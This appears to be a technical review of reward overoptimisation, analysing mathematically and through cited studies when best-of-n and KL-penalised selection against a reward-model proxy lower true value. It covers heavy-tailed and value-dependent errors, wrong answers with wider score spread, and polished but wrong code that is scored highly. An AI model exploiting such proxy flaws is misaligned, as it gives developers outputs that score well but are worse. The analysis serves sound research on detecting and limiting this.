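A table in Majka and El-Mhamdi's paper credits negative covariance with a higher mean of V above a given threshold. This also follows from their assumption about the variances. As c changes, the slope of V on the score changes at the rate

(b − a)/(a + b + 2c)².

If a is greater than b, this is negative, so a lower covariance always makes the slope steeper. If b is greater than a, a lower covariance makes the slope flatter and eventually makes it negative.

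As with the calibrated proxy, however, fewer outputs then reach the threshold. The following figures are for a = 4 and b = 1, with a threshold of 5:

| Correlation of V and X | Share of outputs scoring at least 5 | Mean V of those outputs | Mean V of the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.27% | 4.62 | 4.77 |
| −0.25 | 0.62% | 4.94 | 4.66 |
| −0.5 | 0.19% | 5.50 | 4.62 |
| −0.75 | 0.02% | 6.69 | 4.71 |

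At the fixed threshold, the correlation of −0.75 appears to add two points of true value. But a developer would have to draw about 4,900 answers on average to get one that scored at least 5, compared with 79 under independence. Among the top 1% of answers by proxy score, average true value is slightly lower with the negative correlation than under independence.

At a fixed intensity, the derivative of the gain with respect to c has the same sign as b + c. Lowering c therefore reduces the gain until c reaches −b, and c cannot fall below −b if b is at least as large as a. Comparing at a fixed intensity is usually more relevant, because best-of-n fixes the number of draws and a cap on KL divergence fixes i directly. A fixed threshold makes sense when a particular score has its own meaning, as a pass mark does, and extra draws are easy to get.

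### A straight line cannot turn

Since expected true value is linear in the score, the gain has the same sign at every intensity. If best-of-1,000 does harm, so does best-of-2. Some real proxies look bad from the start, such as the three reward models that favoured wrong programs on MBPP+. But Gui and colleagues found that with Eurus-RM-7B on the same test, the share of correct programs was highest at best-of-2 and had dropped by 6 percentage points by best-of-32. The normal model can't reproduce this rise and fall with any choice of a, b and c.

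*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows both patterns in a model with few enough possible outputs to calculate the results exactly. The mean true reward without selection is 0.31. With one proxy, best-of-n raises it to about 0.68 as n grows, then lowers it towards 0.10 as it increasingly selects one overrated output. With a second proxy, which most overrates an output that is already common, mean true reward declines from the start.

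People often argue informally that proxies are less accurate among high scores. *Test-Time Personalization* (2026) derives the gain from best-of-n by assuming that the correlation between predicted and true reward is roughly the same across all scores. It then argues that the correlation is lower at the top, because data are sparse there and differences in quality are subtle. A lower correlation among top scores is weak evidence of harm by itself, since it also occurs in the jointly normal case, where the slope of expected true reward against predicted reward never changes. Predicting a reversal requires showing that this slope turns negative.

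The slope can change from positive to negative even if the error is normal at each level of true value. Gui and colleagues simulated such errors, making them more variable for worse outputs, and found that best-of-n selection first raised true value and then lowered it as n grew. In one of these cases, the proxy still had a rank accuracy of 83%. If a proxy and true value were jointly normal and the proxy ordered 83% of random pairs correctly, their correlation would be 0.86, and harder selection would always increase expected true value.

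## Heavier-tailed error: same tails, opposite outcomes

A proxy that looks good on ordinary outputs can do harm under strong selection if it rewards a feature that lowers true value, and if extreme amounts of that feature are more common than extremely good outputs. Even a small reduction in true value per unit of the feature can cause this harm, and in the limit of strong selection any reduction is enough.

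Let V₀ be an answer's quality apart from one trade-off feature, such as overconfident phrasing, and let F ≥ 0 be the amount of that feature. Each unit of F raises the score by w and lowers true value by λ:

V = V₀ − λF, U = V₀ + wF, X = U − V = (w + λ)F.

V₀ and F are independent, so the covariance of V and X is −λ(w + λ) · Var(F), which is negative whenever λ is positive. Since F = (U − V₀)/w, we can rewrite true value as V = (1 + λ/w)V₀ − (λ/w)U, and therefore

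E[V | U = t] = (1 + λ/w) · E[V₀ | U = t] − λt/w.

The last term subtracts λ/w for every extra point of score. The other term depends on how much of a high score comes from V₀. V₀ and wF are independent, so the earlier results for independent error apply to this term. If wF has a heavier right tail than V₀, an extreme score comes almost entirely from F. The mean of V₀ then grows more slowly than t, or doesn't grow at all, and mean V falls roughly as −λt/w.

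When λ is zero, the error is wF and is independent of true value. For heavy-tailed F, Kwa and colleagues prove that mean V then returns to the prior mean. If λ is slightly negative, so that the feature increases true value, mean V instead rises without limit. The return to the prior mean therefore occurs only when the feature has exactly no effect on true value, and it marks the boundary between two very different outcomes.

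### A worked case

Let V₀ be standard normal, let F be exponential with mean 1, and set w = 1 and λ = 0.1. The prior mean of V is then −0.1. True value has a correlation of only −0.10 with the error and a fairly strong 0.63 with the score.

At a score of t, an output with V₀ = v must have F = t − v, which has density e^(v − t). Multiplying the normal density by e^v moves its mean from 0 to 1. So V₀ averages about 1 at every high score, F makes up the other t − 1 points, and mean V is close to 1.1 − 0.1t. At lower scores, mean V is lower than this formula gives because F can't be negative. Mean V peaks at 0.74 near t = 3.1, reaches zero at t = 11 and the prior mean at t = 12, and keeps falling.

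For the independent comparison, we draw V and X from the same two distributions but pair them at random. The error is then exponential with mean 1.1, so at every high score each output's weight is proportional to e^(V/1.1). Mean V rises to 0.82 and stays there.

| Share of outputs kept | Mean V with the trade-off | Mean V, independent comparison |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Top half | 0.47 | 0.50 |
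| Top 10% | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Top 1% | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.26 | 0.82 |
| Top 0.01% | 0.03 | 0.82 |
| Top 0.001% | −0.20 | 0.82 |

A developer who kept the top half of outputs would hardly notice the difference. Selection does worse than random choice only when the developer keeps fewer than about one output in 36,000. For best-of-n with large n, mean V is about 0.99 − 0.1 ln n. Best-of-64 still yields a mean V of 0.57, and the gain disappears near n = 55,000.

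Training with a KL penalty gets there sooner. Exponential reweighting by e^(U/β) gives V₀ a mean of 1/β and F a mean of 1/(1 − 1/β), so

mean V = 1/β − 0.1/(1 − 1/β).

This peaks at 0.37 when β is about 1.46, at a KL divergence of 1.2 from the original model. By β = 1.11, where the divergence is 7.1, it has fallen back to the prior mean. Keeping one output in 36,000 corresponds to a divergence of 10.5. Reweighting does more damage at a given divergence because it puts more weight on the highest scores. At β = 1.11, mean V in the independent comparison is 0.81.

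The size of λ determines when the harm arrives:

| λ | Correlation of V and X | Correlation of V and U | Selection is worse than random below this share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.67 | 1 in 800 million |
| 0.1 | −0.10 | 0.63 | 1 in 36,000 |
| 0.2 | −0.20 | 0.55 | 1 in 245 |
| 0.3 | −0.29 | 0.47 | 1 in 46 |
| 0.5 | −0.45 | 0.32 | 1 in 12 |

In all five rows, score and true value are positively correlated. If they were also jointly normal, selection of any strength would raise true value. With an exponential feature, a penalty of 0.05 would never matter in practice, but one of 0.5 would cancel the benefit of keeping the top twelfth.

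### Limits by tail type

The exponential distribution isn't heavy-tailed in the sense used here, so harm doesn't require a heavy tail. It requires only that F has a heavier right tail than V₀. The following limits are for standard normal V₀, w = 1 and positive λ:

| Right tail of F | Mean V, independent comparison | Mean V with the trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded | Rises without limit | Rises without limit |
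| Normal, scale 1 | Rises without limit | Rises without limit if λ < 1, falls without limit if λ > 1 |
| Between normal and exponential, such as e^(−x^1.5) | Rises without limit | Falls without limit |
| Exponential | Levels off above the prior mean | Falls without limit |
| Heavy, such as x⁻³ | Returns to the prior mean | Falls without limit |

The normal row agrees with the previous section, where harm required a sufficiently negative covariance. In the rows below it, any negative covariance is enough to cause harm.

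The middle row has the starkest contrast, because the same two tails lead to unlimited gain or unlimited loss depending on how value and error are paired. But behavior in the limit can have little practical relevance. With λ = 0.1, mean V starts to fall only at a score of about 67, and fewer than one output in 10²⁰⁰ scores that high.

Heavier tails cause harm under much weaker selection. Suppose P(F > x) = (1 + x)⁻³, which gives F a smaller mean and variance than the exponential. With λ = 0.1 and one output in 36,000 kept, mean V is about −4.8, compared with −0.1 for exponential F. The highest-scoring outputs now have far larger F, and their true value falls in proportion.

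The outcomes can also be opposite when V₀ is heavy-tailed. If the tail of V₀ falls like x^(−3.5) and that of F like x^(−3), exceptionally good outputs are too rare to explain most extreme scores but common enough to affect the average. Mean V then grows like √t in the independent comparison, but still falls roughly in proportion to t with the trade-off. The theorem of Kwa and colleagues on heavy-tailed error does not cover this case because it requires a larger gap between the tails.

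A bounded V₀, such as the correctness of an answer, may be the most relevant case for language models. Any unbounded F, even a normal one, has a heavier tail than a bounded V₀. With independent normal error, the results of Gui and colleagues for bounded values imply that strong selection yields the best outputs available. With the trade-off, V₀ also reaches its maximum, but F keeps growing and mean V falls without limit.

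For example, let half of all answers have V₀ = 1 and half V₀ = 0, let F be the absolute value of a standard normal variable, and set w = 1 and λ = 0.5. Score and true value still have a positive correlation of 0.15. But answers that score above about 2.4, the top 9%, have a lower mean true value than answers drawn at random, even though at least 87% of them have V₀ = 1. This kind of harm can therefore occur even when scores are roughly normal, like those of the open reward models.

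The linear model assumes that each further unit of F reduces true value by the same amount, however large F already is. That is doubtful for most real features. For example, another overconfident sentence can't make an already useless answer much worse.

### An example with a worst possible value

Majka and El-Mhamdi study a dependence of a different shape, in which true value has a minimum. V is exponential with mean 1, so its worst value is 0. The error is at least η, and it tends to be larger when V is smaller. More exactly, at a given V,

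P(X > x | V) = exp(−V · ((x/η)^k − 1)) for x ≥ η,

where k is the paper's b − 1. Averaging over V gives P(X > x) = (η/x)^k, a Pareto distribution. Its heavy tail comes entirely from outputs with V near zero. At any fixed positive V, and for k above 1, the tail of the error is light.

Suppose first that we select on the error alone and keep the outputs with X ≥ x. The density of V among these outputs is proportional to e^(−V) times the probability above. This product simplifies to exp(−V · (x/η)^k), so V among these outputs is exponentially distributed with mean (η/x)^k. This mean equals P(X ≥ x), the share of outputs kept, so keeping the 1% with the largest errors leaves a mean true value of exactly 0.01.

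Selecting on the score U = V + X gives the same result in the limit, because extreme scores come almost entirely from X. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that the mean of V above a high threshold t is approximately (η/t)^k, so it tends to 0, the minimum of V, as t increases. If V and X had the same distributions but were independent, the mean would return to 1.

### Do lighter tails do more damage?

The paper draws the surprising conclusion from this formula that true value falls faster when the error has a lighter tail. A larger k does make (η/t)^k smaller at a given high threshold. With η = 1 and a threshold of 30, mean V is about 0.001 for a tail of x⁻² and 0.00004 for a tail of x⁻³.

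But the same threshold is much stricter under the lighter tail, where it keeps one output in 27,000 rather than one in 900. If selection instead keeps a fixed share q of outputs, mean V is approximately q under both tails once selection is strong enough. This is because k changes the size of the errors but not their pairing with true value, so the output with the hundredth-largest error is the same for every k.

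The approximation takes longer to become accurate when the tail is lighter. These are mean values of V for η = 1:

| Share of outputs kept | Error tail x⁻² | Error tail x⁻³ |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 1% | 0.13 | 3.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.95 |
| 0.01% | 0.0001 | 0.0004 |
| 0.001% | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |

With the lighter tail, more than half of the top 1% are there because their true values are excellent (above 5), and very large errors are still rarer than very large true values. With the heavier tail, very large errors are much more common than very large true values, and the top 1% is on average far worse than a random output. So the lighter tail does less damage at any practical selection share. Even at a fixed threshold, the paper's ordering holds only when the threshold is high. At a threshold of 10, mean V is still higher under the lighter tail, at 1.1 compared with 0.14 under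 the heavier one.

In the linear model, by contrast, heavier tails remain worse at a fixed share no matter how strong selection becomes, because true value depends on the amount of F and larger extremes reduce it more. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, true value depends only on how an output's error ranks among all errors. To predict how a heavier tail would affect a real proxy, one would need to know whether an answer with twice as much of the feature is about twice as damaged, as in the linear model, or whether all answers with a lot of it are about equally bad, as in the example.

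### How far true value can fall

If V has a minimum, as it does in that example, strong selection can lower the average V by at most the difference between the prior mean and the minimum. If answers are either right or wrong and 60% of a model's answers are right, the worst outcome is that selection always picks a wrong one, which lowers accuracy by 60 percentage points.

Strong selection can cause this maximum loss even when scores are normally distributed. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) treats best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Whether a second draw helps depends on how often a right answer outscores a wrong one, but the outcome at very large n depends on which group has the heavier upper tail. If right answers have the higher mean score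 but wrong answers have the larger standard deviation, accuracy rises with n and then falls to zero.

Independent error would rule this out, because it would give the scores of both groups the same standard deviation.

Yano and colleagues estimate the number of draws at which the best wrong answer catches up with the best right one as

n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)),

where μ_c and σ_c are the mean and standard deviation of the scores of correct answers, and μ_w and σ_w those of wrong answers. If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.5, n* is about 7. If the standard deviations are 1 and 1.2, it is about 270,000. A modest difference in spread therefore separates a proxy that fails almost at once from one that would never fail in use. The formula gives only the rough scale of the reversal and not the best n.

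Yano and colleagues also use it to decide when to stop sampling without knowing which answers are right. They fit a mixture of two normal distributions to the scores and treat the component with the higher mean as the right answers. This method can't detect a proxy that scores wrong answers higher on average, because it would then swap the labels.

If V has no minimum, as in the linear model, the loss can grow without limit. Whether this applies to a real system depends on what V measures. The correctness of a single answer has a minimum, but any limit on the total harm the answer leads to, for example through dangerous medical advice, may be too far away to matter.

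### The "strong" and "infinite" cases of El-Mhamdi and Hoang

In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's main example of "strong" Goodhart, V is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the independent error has a density that falls like x^(−β) for some β above 3. As selection gets stricter, the correlation between score and true value within the selected group turns negative, then approaches zero.

This happens because when a power-law error is at least x, its expected excess over x is proportional to x. An output of true value v passes a threshold of t only if its error is at least t − v. Worse outputs need larger errors to pass, and those that pass exceed the threshold by more on average, so the highest scores in the selected group tend to belong to its worse members.

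The paper warns that, in this example, one should not keep less than about the top 49% if score and true value have a correlation of 0.9, and that keeping the top 1% safely would take a correlation of 0.99995. These thresholds mark where more selection starts to reduce mean V, which can still be very high at that point. With small errors, it is close to its maximum of 1. Further selection lowers it towards 0.5, the prior mean, but never below, because the error is independent. Majka and El-Mhamdi use "strong" for a worse outcome, in which the goal approaches its minimum. Independent error can't produce that outcome unless the goal never varies.

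In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's "infinite" case, mean V falls without limit. −V is exponential with mean 1, so V is never positive and its prior mean is −1. With probability ½ the error is drawn from a power law, and otherwise it is a fixed negative number. El-Mhamdi and Hoang choose the constants so that the error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of V. The power law's exponent changes with V. At V = v, the probability of an error above x falls like x to the power −(3 + 1/(1 − v)). The exponent is −4 for the best outputs and approaches −3 for extremely bad ones.

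Raising the threshold therefore favours worse outputs. For example, an output with V = −9 has a tail exponent of −3.1, so its chance of passing a threshold t, relative to that of an output with V = 0, grows like t^0.9. Outputs near V = −9 start out about 8,000 times rarer than those near V = 0, so the two become equally common among passing outputs only when the threshold reaches roughly 22,000 times the scale of the error. At still higher thresholds, even worse outputs replace those near V = −9.

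Mean V falls extremely slowly, in proportion to √(ln t). Raising the threshold from 100 to 10,000 times the scale of the error increases √(ln t) by only 41%, but makes passing at least a million times rarer. The example proves that unlimited harm is possible, but it gives little reason to expect much harm at any achievable strength of selection. The linear model with a heavy-tailed feature is more worrying because its mean V falls in proportion to t.

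The infinite case arises because V has no minimum and the error's tail gets thicker as V gets worse. Heavy tails alone would not be enough, because if we kept both distributions but paired V and X at random, mean V could not fall below −1 at any threshold. The covariance here is zero, so the result doesn't come from a negative covariance either.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, interpret these results differently. They suggest that outcomes depend mainly on how heavy the error's tail is relative to the goal's. As the error's tail becomes relatively heavier, they write, outcomes worsen, possibly until the loss is unlimited. They therefore argue that harmful over-optimisation is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, and that developers need a principled limit on optimisation.

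Relative tail thickness can explain why selection stops helping, but not why it would do worse than random, because error that is independent of true value never makes selection worse than random, whatever its tails. Maier and colleagues also argue that optimisation sacrifices valuable features that the proxy leaves out in exchange for small gains in the score. Their conclusion depends much more on this claim about trade-offs than on the tails.

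## Dependence in the tail that the average correlation hides

Strong selection can do unlimited harm even when a proxy's errors average zero at every level of true value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's "infinite" case has this property, but the harm appears only under extremely strong selection. In a simpler example, it appears within the top 2% of outputs.

Let the true value V be standard normal. If V is zero or positive, the score equals V. If V is negative, the score is V plus an error of either +V² or −V², with equal probability, so an output with V = −3 scores either 6 or −12. The error averages zero at every V, so it is uncorrelated with V. The score's correlation with true value is fairly high, at 0.63.

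With a threshold of 6, a good output passes only if V is at least 6, which happens about once in a billion draws. A bad output passes if its error is positive and V + V² is at least 6, which requires V to be −3 or lower. That happens about once in 1,500 draws. So practically every output that passes has V below −3, and the mean V of those that pass is −3.28.

| Share of outputs kept | Threshold | Mean V |
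|---|---|---|
| Top half | 0.16 | 0.58 |
| Top 10% | 1.4 | 1.10 |
| Top 1% | 2.7 | −0.68 |
| Top 0.1% | 5.4 | −3.17 |
| Top 0.01% | 9.0 | −3.79 |

A developer who kept the top tenth of outputs by proxy score would raise mean true value, V, by more than one standard deviation and might well conclude that the proxy was safe. Selection becomes worse than random once the developer keeps fewer than about one output in 65. If errors with the same distribution were independent of V, mean V would level off at 0.5 as selection tightened, because the errors' right tail is roughly exponential.

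Overestimates and underestimates of bad outputs cancel on average, but this doesn't help, because selection keeps the overestimated outputs and discards the rest. A bad output with a score of −12 would have failed even with an accurate score, so underestimating it doesn't offset the overestimates that let other bad outputs through.

Thomas and Kwa set this problem as an exercise and answer it in *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*. The task is to find an evaluator with E[X | V] = 0 for which selection still drives the mean of V to minus infinity. Their answer uses the same device, an error of random sign that grows quickly as V gets worse. They add that it works for any distribution of V with a finite mean and no lower limit, as long as the error grows fast enough. If V has a lower limit, the device can only push the mean of V down to that limit.

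The variance of the error in these examples grows without bound as V falls, which may seem like cheating. Thomas and Kwa leave finding an example with bounded variance as a further exercise. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's infinite case is one such example, since its error has the same variance at every level of V.

### When only mediocre outputs get noisy scores

Selection can be unsafe even if the error averages zero and has a light tail at every level of true value. Kwa and colleagues give an example in a footnote. V is again standard normal. The error is normal with mean zero and variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise.

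If the error were normal with variance 4 at every V, mean V would increase by one point for every five points of score, without limit. In the counterexample it has a finite limit, which the footnote gives as 0, the prior mean. The limit actually appears to be 1. At a high threshold t, an output outside the range from −1 to 1 can pass only if V itself is at least t, and such outputs are far rarer than large errors. So nearly all the outputs that pass come from inside the range. Within it, the weight of an output with true value v is roughly proportional to

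e^(−v²/2) · e^(−(t − v)²/8),

and expanding the second square gives a factor of e^(tv/4). As t grows, this factor tilts the weight more and more steeply towards the upper end of the range, at v = 1. The approach is slow. Among outputs that score above 10, about one in two million, mean V is still only 0.57.

Strong selection in this example does not return true value to its starting point, but it doesn't raise it without limit either. In the limit, mean V cannot exceed 1, because outputs with V above 1 get no boost from error and have to pass on their true value alone.

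The example also shows that a more accurate proxy can be worse to select on. Removing the error outside the middle range cuts the average error variance from 4 to 2.7. At a threshold of 1, which keeps the top 37%, the more accurate proxy does better, with a mean V of 0.74 compared with 0.45 for the noisier proxy with independent error. At a threshold of 4, which keeps the top 1.8%, it does worse, with a mean V of 0.32 compared with 1.10. The proxy with independent error does well at the higher threshold only because excellent outputs get large overestimates as often as mediocre ones do.

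### Errors that vary most for bad outputs

More generally, suppose that the error at true value v is normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ(v). The probability density of a score s among outputs of value v is then, apart from a factor of 1/σ(v), proportional to e raised to the power

−(s − v)²/(2σ²) = −s²/(2σ²) + sv/σ² − v²/(2σ²).

The first term on the right depends on the spread σ but not on the true value, and it grows in proportion to s². The true value first appears in the second term, which grows only in proportion to s. At very high scores the first term therefore dominates, and the outputs with the largest spread account for nearly all of the top scores, however low their true value.

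Gui and colleagues prove this for bounded V, provided the spread varies continuously with true value and is largest at a single level of it. The mean true value under best-of-n then tends to that level as n grows. They call the result "scale beats shift". If the outputs with the noisiest scores are worse than average, strong selection does worse than random choice, and if they are the very worst outputs, strong selection ends up choosing them.

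If several levels of true value tie for the largest spread, the second term breaks the tie in favour of the best of them. In the footnote of Kwa and colleagues, all outputs between −1 and 1 have the same spread, so the limit is 1, the best value among them. Gui and colleagues describe a similar tie for errors proportional to the size of V, where the spread is largest at both extremes. Selection then tends towards the worst possible value if it is further from zero than the best, and towards the best if they are equally far from zero.

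Gui and colleagues ran simulations to see how soon selection starts to do harm. True value V was spread evenly between −1.73 and 1.73, and the error's spread was about 7.4 times as large for the worst outputs as for the best. They scaled the noise to give six correlations between score and true value, from 0.5 to 0.95, and drew 20,000 sets of 512 candidates for each. At correlations of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, mean true value peaked at n = 4, 6, 12 and 32 and then fell. At a correlation of 0.5, it fell by 1.94 between the peak and n = 512. Since no output can be better than 1.73, the mean must have ended below the prior mean of zero. At 0.9 and 0.95, no decline appeared within 512 draws, although the theorem implies that one eventually occurs.

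They then reversed the pattern, so that the best outputs had the noisiest scores. The six correlations between score and true value were the same as before, but true value was now highest at n = 512 every time. A developer who knew only these correlations and that the errors averaged zero at every level of true value could not have told the two sets of proxies apart.

More testing at small n doesn't solve this, because no results up to a given n can rule out a decline beyond it. Gui and colleagues show that changing the response curve only in the top share δ of scores changes the best-of-n result by at most nδ times the range of true value. If a proxy goes wrong only in the top 1 in 100,000 scores, this can move the best-of-100 result by at most 0.1% of that range.

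### The best wrong answer against the best right one

The same mechanism applies when answers are either right or wrong. Suppose half of all answers are right (V = 1), half are wrong (V = 0), and scores are normally distributed in each group. Right answers have a mean score of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while wrong answers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The error averages zero in both groups, so it is uncorrelated with correctness, and a right answer outscores a wrong one 71% of the time.

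This proxy meets the condition that Yano and colleagues give for a rise followed by a fall, since right answers score higher on average and wrong answers vary more. Their turning point n* comes from a standard approximation. The highest of n normal draws lies about √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the mean. Setting this height equal for the two groups gives

μ_c + σ_c√(2 ln n) = μ_w + σ_w√(2 ln n),

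with c for correct answers and w for wrong ones. Solving for √(2 ln n) gives z = (μ_c − μ_w)/(σ_w − σ_c), and n* is e^(z²/2). Here z is 2, so n* is about 7. If the wrong answers had a standard deviation of 1.25, z would be 4 and n* about 3,000.

The same z gives the exact threshold at which selection stops helping. That threshold is z standard deviations above each group's mean, so equal shares of both groups pass. Any stricter threshold passes a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones. Selection is then worse than random, which happens when the developer keeps fewer than one answer in 44 if the standard deviation is 1.5, or fewer than one in 32,000 if it is 1.25.

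Best-of-n gives the following shares of right answers:

| Draws | Wrong answers' standard deviation 1.5 | Wrong answers' standard deviation 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 65% | 70% |
| 30 | 56% | 74% |
| 64 | 50% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 21% | 67% |

The best number of draws can be far from n*. In the left column, accuracy peaks at about five draws, close to the n* of 7. In the right column, it peaks at around 30 draws, a hundredth of n*, and falls to 63% with best-of-3,000. A developer who treated n* as a recommended number of draws would do well in the first case but lose 11 percentage points of accuracy in the second.

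Gui and colleagues describe a strict order of precedence that applies beyond normal distributions. The group with the heavier upper tail supplies the extreme scores. If both tails have the same shape, the group with the larger spread does, and the difference in means matters only if the spreads are also equal. Yano and colleagues reach similar conclusions from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. They distinguish four patterns, because accuracy can rise or fall at first and can end at 1 or 0.

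Even when right answers dominate the upper tail of scores, a reward model is a poor substitute for a perfect checker. If a share p of answers is right, the probability that a perfect checker finds no right answer among n samples shrinks like e^(−np). Yano and colleagues find that when scores are normally distributed, with a wider spread for right answers (σ_c) than for wrong ones (σ_w), the reward model's failure rate shrinks only like n^(1 − (σ_c/σ_w)²), apart from more slowly varying factors.

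Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, define reward hacking as a fall in true reward beyond some strength of selection while the proxy score keeps rising. They state a theorem that, for any bounded true reward, the true reward under best-of-n either moves in one direction as n increases or reverses exactly once. A single reversal would make the best n easy to search for, and their tuning algorithm looks for that point.

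The claim also requires that the response curve itself turn at most once. Suppose answers are always wrong in the lowest 30% of scores, right from there to the 90th percentile, wrong from there to the 99.9th, and right in the top 0.1%. Accuracy is then 60% for a single draw, 72% for best-of-2, 5% for best-of-45 and 99% for best-of-5,000. This curve is contrived, but averaging over easy and hard prompts that peak at different ranks can also produce several turns, as Gui and colleagues point out.

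### How often do wrong answers have the wider spread?

Yano and colleagues looked for their condition in real scores. They used an existing collection of 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model, covering mathematics, formal proofs and competitive programming. They scored every response with six reward models that rank highly on a public benchmark, then simulated best-of-n 1,000 times for each n.

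Yano and colleagues report detailed statistics for six reward models on three sets of responses to mathematics problems. Right answers had the higher mean score in all 18 combinations of model and response set, and wrong answers had the larger variance in 16. On individual problems, both conditions held in 71% of cases. They take this pattern as evidence that reward hacking may be frequent in practice.

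The extra spread in wrong answers' scores is rather weak evidence, because variance counts very low scores as well as very high ones, and only the high ones can win. In most of the 16 combinations, wrong answers' scores were skewed towards low values, so much of the extra spread was probably harmless. The normal model is also a rough fit. For the four Skywork reward models on one of the sets, wrong answers' scores passed a standard test of normality on only 9% to 45% of problems.

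Accuracy over all problems also kept rising. Yano and colleagues tabulate results for four of the six reward models, and best-of-8,192 beat best-of-32 with all four. With the smallest Skywork model, for example, accuracy rose from 32.6% to 37.3%. But on the problems where selection backfired, accuracy with the same reward model fell from 15.8% to 3.7%.

The second pair of numbers probably exaggerates the danger, since it covers only problems on which selection failed. And when a simulation draws 8,192 times from a pool of 10,000 answers, each problem's result depends largely on the few highest-scoring answers. If the top one is wrong, accuracy on that problem has to collapse. The experiment shows that selection can fail on single problems while the average rises, but it doesn't give a good estimate of how often this happens.

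The same experiment tested the stopping rule that fits a mixture of two normal distributions to the scores. After at least 32 draws, it stops sampling if the distribution with the lower mean has the larger spread and the number of draws has reached the estimated n*.

With a maximum of 8,192 draws, the rule cut sampling by 21% to 32%, depending on the reward model, and changed overall accuracy by between −0.1 and +0.7 percentage points. On the problems where selection backfired, accuracy rose by only 2 to 6 points. With the smallest Skywork model, the rule raised it from 3.7% to 7.9%, whereas stopping at 32 draws would have kept it at 15.8%. The gain may be small partly because n* can be far larger than the best number of draws, as in the right-hand column above. So far the rule looks more useful for saving computation than for preventing harm.

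Wrong answers had the higher mean score on 11% of problems, where the rule misclassifies them as right. This error matters only if right answers also have the larger spread, because accuracy would then recover with more draws. Both conditions held on 1.4% of problems.

### Public test pools

In the public pools that Gui and colleagues examined, failures were rare when averaged over prompts. Of the 65 combinations of reward model and task, only the six mentioned earlier had a top-scoring eighth that was worse than average, and all six were in code generation. One of them, which used Eurus-RM-7B, met the paper's strict statistical definition of a rise followed by a fall.

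In these six cases, the wrong programs that scored near the top were polished. They were about 13% longer than other wrong programs and more likely to parse without errors, define the requested function and include documentation. They were also 13 percentage points less likely to contain examples or checks of their own output. Gui and colleagues caution that these are only associations, so it isn't clear that the reward models were responding to the polish.

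Whether a reward model failed also depended on which language model had written the programs. For Eurus-RM-7B, the top eighth was 13 percentage points better than average when Llama-3-8B had written the programs and 13 points worse when Claude 3 Haiku had. The other five reward models also did well on programs from some language models and badly on programs from others. Testing a reward model on one language model's outputs is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform on another's.

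In a more controlled study, Gui and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter model write 256 answers to each of 500 competition problems and 1,319 school-level problems in mathematics. Four reward models scored the answers, and under normal conditions accuracy showed no statistically clear decline with any of them up to best-of-256. There was one clear failure when the researchers removed the question and presented the answer alone as a user's message. With the reward model Tulu-3 8B, accuracy on the competition problems then fell by 6 points between best-of-4 and best-of-256. It did not clearly fall when they kept the usual chat format and replaced the question with a placeholder, so the unfamiliar format is a more likely cause than the missing question.

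For the public pools, they also tested whether a developer could avoid the harm by limiting the number of draws. They split each pool in half. If the four highest-scoring responses per prompt were worse than average in one half, they found the number of draws that worked best in that half and used it as the cap for the other half. Otherwise they kept all 32 draws.

| | Gain from the cap over best-of-32 | Gain from softer selection |
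|---|---|---|
| All 65 combinations | 0.9 points | 0.7 points |
| The six with a bad top eighth | 9.2 points | 9.2 points |

The softer method chooses randomly among the 32 responses, favoring higher-ranked ones, and tunes the strength of that preference on the same half of the data. It worked about as well as the cap. For four of the six reward models, the best number of draws was one, so the cap worked there by turning selection off. A developer would do better to stop using those reward models for code.

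These failures were also quite visible in the reward model's accuracy across all scores, not just the top ones. In the six bad combinations, the model ranked a right program above a wrong one only 39% to 54% of the time, so some did worse than chance. This accuracy predicted where a cap would help almost as well as the measure based on the top scores. Given one case where a cap clearly helped and one where it didn't, accuracy correctly distinguished them 97% of the time, compared with 98% for the top-score measure. The spread of the scores, which a developer can compute without knowing which answers are right, was useless for predicting where a cap would help.

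The public pools therefore contain no convincing example of a proxy that ranks ordinary outputs well but fails among the outputs it scores highest. Eurus-RM-7B comes closest, but its ranking accuracy was only 54%. The pools stop at 32 responses per prompt, so they can't show failures that appear only with more responses.

### An older decline and its possible causes

The best-known example of true reward falling comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022). They trained small reward models to imitate a larger one, whose scores they treated as the true reward. As they optimized harder against the small models, the larger model's score first rose and then fell.

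But an appendix to their paper contains a result that, as *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* notes, implies that true value rises without limit under harder selection if the error is independent of true value and is either bounded or normal. The decline must therefore come from something this simple model leaves out, and the two candidates are heavy tails and dependence.

Kwa and colleagues, who found light tails in open reward models, favour an explanation based on dependence, in the form of high-error features that people dislike. They also mention that better search methods might still find heavy tails in open reward models, or that the OpenAI models used in 2022 might have had heavier-tailed errors than the open ones.

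One test for heavy tails used an automated search that altered text one token at a time to find strings with very high scores from the reward model Starling 7B-alpha. The best string scored only 1.9 points above the language model's average, although the language model would almost never have written it. A model that produced this string 1% of the time would raise its mean score by about 0.02 points, at a KL divergence of 13 from the original. If the tails were heavy, much smaller changes to the model could produce much larger rewards. But the search covered a tiny fraction of all possible strings, so it can't rule out heavy tails.

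How far true reward falls could help decide between the explanations. A fall below the starting point would require dependence between the error and true reward, whatever the shape of the tails. A smaller fall is compatible with either explanation.

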